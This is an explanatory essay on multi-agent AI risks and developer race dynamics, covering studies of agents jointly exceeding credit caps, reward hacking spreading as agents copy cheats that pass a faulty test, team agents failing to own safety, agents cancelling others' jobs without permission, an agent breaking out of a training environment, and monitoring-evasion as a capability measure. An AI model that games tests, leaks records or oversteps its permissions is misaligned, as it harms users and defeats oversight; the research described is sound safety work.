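Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulated customer service department in which five agents, with roles such as support, billing and retention, dealt with the same customer in turn. Each agent could issue credit up to its own limit, and the company capped the customer's total at $40 a quarter. If each agent's limit were $25 (an invented figure), the support agent could give $25 for a late delivery and the retention agent could give another $25 to stop the customer leaving. Each payment would be within the agent's limit, but together they would exceed the cap by $10. A safety test that compared each agent's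 payments with its own limit would pass both agents.

The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and all ten models did so at least once. They could look up earlier payments, but they checked less often and paid out more when under stronger pressure to meet performance targets. The simulated customer tried to get as much as possible, so the failure rate with ordinary customers might be lower. Ma and colleagues recommend a running total that covers every agent's payments. After they repaired the workflow, the cap held in all 20 new runs, but they tested the repair on only one model.

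Whether this is a structural risk under the counterfactual test depends on who counts as an actor. If five agents each pay $15, the total is $75, and removing any one of them still leaves $60, so correcting one agent would not have prevented the harm. But all five work for one company, which can add a running total of their payments. If the company counts as a single actor, this is a design fault, not a structural risk.

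### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one incorrect test that every correct solution failed. They were not allowed to write code to suit the test and were supposed to report any task that could not be done. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of them on a single model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

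Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the agents cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The first cheats therefore came from the instructions rather than from being in a team, but the team gave other agents a chance to copy them.

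Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Although nothing in these networks was labelled as accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit does not always last. It lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

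This does not fit neatly into any of Hammond and colleagues' three failures, since the agents were neither in conflict nor colluding. It is closer to a network effect. It may also be partly a problem with particular models, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. If every model did that, cheating would not spread. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists copying in one setting may not resist it in another.

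### Why rejecting the cheat did little

Vaid added an AI reviewer to check the code, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can show. Deleting rejected code from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test this.

The label had some effect. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but 68% of the time when a further line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In their written reasoning, agents often said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted. Such explanations can be unreliable, but the experiments that changed only the label support this one.

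Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An honest agent's note in the record, placed above its own code, made almost no difference. A company that wants honest agents to influence the others should therefore let them send messages before the automatic check gives its result, and should not mark work as accepted until it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

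### When safety is nobody's job

A team can also fail when every agent does its part properly. One task in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 patients used to test it, 28 had sepsis, so it had to catch at least 27 of them. That costs at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how far to put patients before savings.

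The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models they tried, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that could attract more readers by showing more misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on a different task.

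Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd often fail to help. They had another model read the records of each run. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Some said the failure was another agent's job to fix, and others argued that it did not need fixing. Users usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but here that meant no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

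These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task. This is good evidence that they cause the gap, but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, and the model reading the records had access to each run's outcome. In the news task the figure was only 16%, which could be chance. Ma and colleagues observed a similar lapse in a simulated company where one agent asked a specialist agent for confidential records. In 70 of 90 runs, the person who had made the request received information they had no right to see. The specialist never asked what that person was allowed to know, although it could have.

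### Why a safety lead helped more than a group chat

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing how the team worked. The table shows how many percentage points some of these changes added to the team's safety score, estimated across all five models. In one task the score is the share of sepsis cases the team caught, and in the other it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

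| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The group chat's effect varied widely around its average. In the sepsis task, the chat recovered most of the gap for the team using Mythos Preview, but the team using Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with a chat than without one. A chat lets agents raise problems but doesn't require any of them to look for problems.

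Mutual critique was no more reliable. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing each other and the manager reviewing everyone, then repeated all three with instructions to check the safety of the whole system. The results were probably poor because a reviewer could only approve one programmer's part or send it back, whereas the safety lead had to make sure that the finished program was safe and could edit any file. In the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either, as one would expect if the problem is that everyone shares responsibility.

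The written specification seems to work differently. It made agents more cautious in writing their own parts, but it did not lead them to test the program more or find more failures. This may be why the lead and the specification worked best together. Even with both, the Opus 4.6 team's news recommender remained 8 points below the single agent's. Greater safety also had a drawback here, because a program that catches more sepsis cases treats more people.

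In other tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with plainly unethical requests such as getting around sanctions. The researchers gave one agent authority over the proposal's ethics and placed it outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, teams with this ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent did.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

All the agents in those teams worked towards the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different person. It compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for every user, using 77 scenarios in four settings.

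In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator completed 64% of the most valuable work possible, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message each other and 7% for a team whose agents could not. Many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work, but few users would want their colleagues' agents to interfere with their jobs.

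With four or eight users, Claude teams with a lead that ranked jobs by value outperformed the coordinator. In another setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Putting a lead in charge of checkout helped no more than running the scenario again. The assistant placing the order had usually received the request but often hadn't read it yet. When the researchers blocked checkout until that assistant had read all its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of the cases they had previously failed, compared with 46% when they just tried again.

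More communication sometimes made teams less successful. In a simulated clinic where callers' agents competed for urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them, although both kinds of team could read shared notes. Giving every agent stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of teams with messaging to 95%, above the 84% achieved with a coordinator. A coordinator helps when nobody is setting priorities, but not when agents already have the right priorities and miss a message.

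### How far the simulations can be trusted

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for a simulation of interacting agents: it should reproduce the harmful pattern, identify the process that causes it, and agree with evidence from real use. Vaid's experiments do well on the first two because they often changed a single label or sentence at a time. Srinivasan and colleagues identify a plausible process for the sepsis task but a much weaker one for the news task. None of these studies meets the third condition.

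The researchers also chose tasks in which the agents could not meet every demand. Every one of Vaid's problems had a faulty test, Srinivasan and colleagues' software tasks had incompatible goals, and Paliskara and colleagues' users asked for more than was available. Real companies have faulty tests and tight budgets too, but the studies don't measure how often, so we can't conclude that 94% of agents in a real software team would copy a cheat. The studies do give companies reason to test the whole team they plan to use, including how it responds to one bad example.

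There is some evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in spring 2026. This shows that groups of agents can do damage, but not that a single agent in the same position would have behaved better.

### Where nobody can appoint a lead

A company can name a safety lead because it controls every agent in the team. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations by how much common authority the agents are under. One organisation may govern every agent. Several organisations may accept shared rules, such as those of a marketplace. Or agents may meet on the open internet, where no authority covers them all and it is safest for an agent to assume that it can't trust a stranger.

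If a company builds a team of agents to serve human customers and a customer sends an AI assistant instead, the company no longer governs every agent involved, and it may not notice the change. Its safety lead can still correct the company's own agents, but the company can't edit the customer's assistant or make it read a specification.

Suppose the five service agents in the earlier example belonged to five companies, all compensating the same customer for one late parcel. Each company could stay within its own limit without knowing what the others had paid. If one company stopped paying, the other four might still pay too much together, so this version passes the counterfactual test. A shared running total would solve the problem, but the companies would have to pool customer records, which carries the same risk to competition as in the RealPage case.

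The rule that blocked checkout is more promising because it needs no lead and no pooling of private data. A food-ordering platform could apply it to every assistant that places orders there, whoever owns the assistant. The clinic's stricter instructions would be harder to apply. They worked because the researchers controlled every agent, but a real clinic can't rewrite the instructions of its patients' assistants. It could only refuse bookings that break its rules.

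*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending such outside rules to agents in general through a "governance graph", a formal description of who may do what, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitors would watch the agents as they work and apply rewards and penalties, so that following the rules becomes each agent's best option even if its training has failed. This resembles the fine on careless taxi firms, except that software would do much of the inspecting.

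Their follow-up work on pricing agents suggests that instructions alone may fail to prevent collusion that outside enforcement can reduce. Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents did respond to instructions, so enforcement's advantage may depend on the model and on how much an agent stands to gain. Enforcement also needs someone to run the monitors and collect the penalties. A marketplace can do both because it can exclude agents that break its rules, though it may hesitate to exclude a customer who spends a lot.

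On the open internet, agents' owners would have to agree to the rules voluntarily, and those who would gain most from breaking them have especially little reason to agree. Penalties also depend on knowing whose agent misbehaved, since a ban does little to an owner who can register a new agent under another name. Reid and colleagues list standards for identifying agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

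## Competition between AI developers over speed and safety

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often say they would go more slowly if their rivals did. In July 2026, senior staff at several of them signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work and asked for limits that would also bind other developers. Nobody yet has the authority to make every developer follow the same rules, a difficulty much like the one facing owners of AI agents on the open internet.

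### How cautious teams end up hurrying

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) set out the standard model of this competition in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

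In the model, winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s* and one of them cuts its own by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* instead of the (1 − *e*)*s* that a rival's win would have brought, a gain of *es*. But the team also loses *d* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Cutting therefore pays as long as *es*/μ is more than 1/*n*, and the teams stop at

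*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With five teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1/2, there is no risk if every team chooses full safety, and each can expect 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 30%, and it can expect 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. The other four have the same reason to cut. All five end up at a safety level of 0.4, where the probability of disaster is 60% and each team can expect only 0.24, less than the 0.6 it would have expected if all had kept full safety.

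If one team alone then returned to full safety, it would win about once in 500 races, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to 59.9%. This structural risk therefore very clearly passes the counterfactual test.

The risk depends heavily on how many teams there are and how much they mind losing:

| Teams | Risk of disaster if *e* = 1/2 | Risk of disaster if *e* = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
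| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the five teams in the example learns its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety level of only a third of that capability, and the average risk rises from 60% to 72%. (When teams know their own strength and barely mind losing, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because the best of five is usually stronger than the best of two and can afford more caution.)

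When everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.7, the runner-up's is 0.6, and *e* is still 1/2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing one just below 0.4. Winning this way is worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 0.25, so the runner-up chooses the lower safety level. The leader can prevent this only by choosing a safety level of 0.2 or less, which means a risk of at least 80%. A leader that was ahead by 0.5 or more could choose full safety and still win.

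### Whether developers are in such a race

The model assumes that there is a single winner, that each team chooses only once, and that safety work always slows development, all of which are debatable. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people are too quick to see an arms race, since a developer that expects powerful AI to kill everyone gains little by building it first. Likewise, in the model, five teams with μ = 1 all choose full safety if *e* is 0.2 or less. So whether there is a race depends partly on how bad each developer thinks losing would be, and talk of a race can make losing seem worse.

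Developers also trust themselves more than one another. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic hurries but only 60% when someone else does, then it is a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone. The arithmetic is correct, but every developer can make the same calculation about itself, and they cannot all be more careful than the rest.

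Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom but thinks competition can also reward safety. He calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when the more careful company is also in the lead, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

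Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to the "top" on safety standards and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and draws its rivals into both. If the standard at the "top" is still too low, reaching it is a poor reason to accept a faster race towards superintelligence.

Recent events give Amodei some support. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its training progress that companies usually keep secret, and Anthropic published its own 12 days later. But a company loses fairly little by copying a rival's openness. The race model is about delay, and a company that delays may lose customers and its lead, so good publicity would have to make up for much more.

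### What one firm's delay achieves

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. No incident had prompted the delay; he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

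The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later as a result. Lifland (2026), who gives this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

The estimate reduces the six-week delay to three days because it assumes that Anthropic's research and development continue in the meantime. Staff can still look for better training methods to use when the run starts in January, and the computers reserved for pretraining can do other work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would tempt someone inside the company to expose it.

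Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland's group estimates that if this applied throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. In the same model, that would cause delays of about two months and three and a half to five months respectively, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges. They are larger than the two or three days estimated for the six-week delay because a waiting period slows the whole process by which each model helps to make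 the next, while the six-week delay interrupts only one step.

A company's lead also limits how long it can delay progress by stopping. If the leader is three months ahead and halts for good, the runner-up reaches the same point three months after the leader would have. By Amodei's figures, one American company could delay progress by at most a few months, and all the American companies together by perhaps 6 to 12 months, which is roughly their lead over Chinese models. The true limits may be higher, because followers learn from the leader and would slow down without one.

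The delay may still have been justified. Its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and a count of days until dangerous capabilities arrive does not measure either. Preventing even one theft of the weights may be reason enough for six weeks of work. OpenAI had also paused on its own in September, when it stopped work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. That pause came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Two leading developers therefore gave up some speed within three months, which a strict reading of the race model would not predict. However, both pauses were short, and neither company offered to stay behind its competitors.

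In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to his staff three ways the industry might develop AI safely: an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the main laboratories, or one company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else (The Information, *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*). A Chinese summary of that report, 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), adds that he favoured the inspectorate and opposed the single company. He also told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for others to agree.

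### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers promise in their safety frameworks to put certain safeguards in place before they train or release more dangerous models, but make those promises conditional on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Under its policy of October 2024, since revised, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

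Such a clause is reasonable in the five-team example, since the one careful team gives up its chance of winning and barely changes the risk. It can also help keep others careful, just as the two taxi firms in the earlier example could both leave their brakes on because each knew the other would respond to cheating. But that threat worked because each firm could see the other's brake and would lose money once the other turned it off. A developer decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, often with little knowledge of them, and a rival that already ignores the danger may not care if others start to ignore it too. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could loosen all their promises.

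### A limit based on predicting text

On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to Constantin, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

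They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* (the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

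Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from getting better at predicting text, so perplexity tracks progress even when nobody knows which abilities will appear next. He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity (the loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Under a common limit, developers would promise not to go further until they had met a concrete goal, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

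Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but finds three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. One is that it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures he used, which compare OpenAI's models on an overall capability score:

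| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat while giving up almost nothing. Companies usually try to make their scores look good, but under a limit they would want a bad score, and small changes in training can worsen a model's loss without making the finished model weaker. Finally, he objects that developers who could not pretrain further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater danger of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica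 (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also points out that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train.

Comparing models by their loss per token can mislead even when developers report it honestly. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as every developer tested its models on the same text and none had trained on it.

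Kaplan works for a competitor whose models would look closer to the limit in a careless comparison, but his examples don't depend on his word because they use OpenAI's own models. He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using all four would capture more of what matters and be harder to game all at once. However, the parties would have three more measures to dispute, and a model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide that ability in a test.

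### What would make a limit hold

Computing power is the obvious alternative, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calls perplexity a much better guide than compute for this reason. If training methods became three times as efficient in a year, a developer under a fixed cap could do the equivalent of three times as much training by the end of it, so the cap would have to be lowered every year to keep the same effect. Lifland nonetheless prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that block a model until its developer has shown it to be safe, which depend on much harder judgements.

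Because the measures that track danger best are hard to inspect, a workable agreement would probably combine them with measures that are easier to inspect but become less accurate over time. It would cap computing power, which inspectors can check from outside, and have people with access to the company test finished models.

Anthropic has already let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier developer. Such evaluators could recalculate a reported loss and notice if staff had changed the training to make it look worse. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also plan to launch a joint standards body in late 2026 or early 2027, but disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. A body funded by the companies it inspects would have to be able to publish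 findings they dislike. Much of the progress in training methods comes from small experiments, which are harder to monitor than big training runs that use thousands of chips for weeks.

In the race model, the penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how likely inspectors are to catch it. Suppose the five teams have agreed on full safety. The most profitable way to cheat is to cut safety to 0.85, which raises the cheater's chance of winning to 35% and its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.6225. If inspectors always caught the cheating, a penalty slightly above 0.0225, or about 2% of the value of winning safely, would be enough to deter it. If they caught it one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 0.225. For a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars, a fine of nearly a quarter of that value is hard to imagine and would be even harder to collect. Better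 inspection is much more practical than larger penalties, but it also reveals each team's position to its rivals. In the model, teams that know each other's positions take greater risks if the agreement later breaks down. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give its competitors a clearer picture, but judged shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing the figures.

### When the law forbids a slowdown

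Competitors who agree to offer customers less may be breaking American competition law, whatever their motive. Pricing agents can stay within the law because they don't have to agree on anything, but developers who want a dependable limit on their speed need an agreement. A developer can slow down in the hope that others will follow, but it takes a legal risk if it first asks them to promise to do so.

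On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a lawsuit of illegally agreeing to slow development, which the subscribers said would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence, as Huamani describes it, is mostly public. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced agreement the same day. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they want competition to hold each one responsible for its own safety.

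Public statements of support fall short of a binding pact, and the companies can argue that they had not agreed on anything specific. A detailed common limit would be easier to challenge under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, rejecting the defense that competition itself was dangerous because low bids would lead to unsafe work. Courts are usually more lenient toward technical standards, so an agreement to run the same safety test before release would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to stop making models more capable.

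AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and would structure safety talks differently. Others doubt that anyone needs an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel.

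It is reasonable to suspect that a safety agreement between AI developers would also protect their profits, since the same clauses may do both. OpenAI itself writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Which companies would gain depends on the kind of limit. Expensive tests and resident inspectors burden small newcomers most. A ceiling on capability burdens the leaders most, because they have to wait while everyone else catches up.

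Amodei has asked for less than a full exemption. He wants the government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between developers. The Department of Justice can already tell companies in advance, by letter, that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but this does not stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did. A statute would solve the problem more thoroughly, because developers would only have to obey a limit set by Congress, and no one would need to prove or excuse an agreement. Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power, though he expects arguments over how officials use it, given the current state of the science of risk assessment.

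A court could also, in principle, impose a common limit. If someone sued all the leading developers and won an order to halt, none of them would have to fear falling behind the others. But the order would not bind developers outside the case, and a judge would have to decide for the whole industry in a dispute between a few parties.

### Developers outside the agreement

Any limit on AI development fails to cover some developers, and the people most opposed to limits expect the least careful developers to benefit. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, a careless one will build the first superintelligence. In the race model, a team that returns to full safety alone likewise loses to a less careful team.

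How much this counts against a limit depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that the United States can take reasonable precautions while it restricts China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that there are ways to hold China back besides developing AI faster. On that view, the United States could slow down for some months without losing its lead. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than any lead, so a purely American limit would end before the work was done. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

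Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei also wants talks with China, and he welcomed a hotline the two governments have set up for reporting AI incidents. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American developers resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing. They would need to know how far ahead they were, and China would have strong reason to hide its progress.

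## AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence

Nuclear-armed states deter each other largely by keeping some weapons where an enemy can't find or destroy them. Secrecy about where those weapons are therefore helps to keep the peace, whereas secrecy about AI progress would make a joint slowdown harder to arrange. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that AI that helps to find hidden weapons could give both sides reason to fire early in a crisis, even if people make every decision. The best-known diplomatic response, a promise by the American and Chinese leaders to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, does almost nothing to solve this problem.

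### How a second strike deters

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacks first. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani called it the cornerstone of deterrence, because a first strike is suicidal as long as the victim can do unacceptable damage in return. A summary of the interview by Rodriguez lists three ways to undermine this capability. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that stop the missiles that survive.

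In a hypothetical example, state B has 200 warheads and state A is considering a counterforce attack, meaning an attack on those warheads. A's missile defence has an 80% chance of stopping each incoming warhead.

| Share of B's warheads destroyed | Warheads left | Chance that A's defence stops them all |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 1% |
| 95% | 10 | 11% |
| 99% | 2 | 64% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 80% |

An improvement from 90% to 99.5% leaves B with one warhead instead of 20. Even one could destroy a city, so A still has no sensible reason to attack in peacetime.

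A crisis is different because A may fear that B is about to fire. Suppose there is no missile defence, and A's leaders score the damage from all 200 of B's warheads at 100, from 20 at 90 and from one at 10. If they think B will fire first with probability *p*, the expected damage from waiting is 100*p*. If attacking would leave B with 20 warheads, the damage from attacking is 90, so it looks better than waiting only if *p* is above 90%. If attacking would leave B with one, it looks better as soon as *p* is above 10%.

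B's leaders can do the same calculation. They know that a slight suspicion might now be enough for A to attack, and that an attack would destroy nearly all their weapons, so they have more reason to fire while they can. That makes A's suspicion more reasonable, even if neither side wants a war.

### Defensive steps that look like preparation for attack

B could try to protect itself by building more warheads, or by preparing to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack. Either step looks to A much like preparation to strike first. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, and the second state responds in kind.

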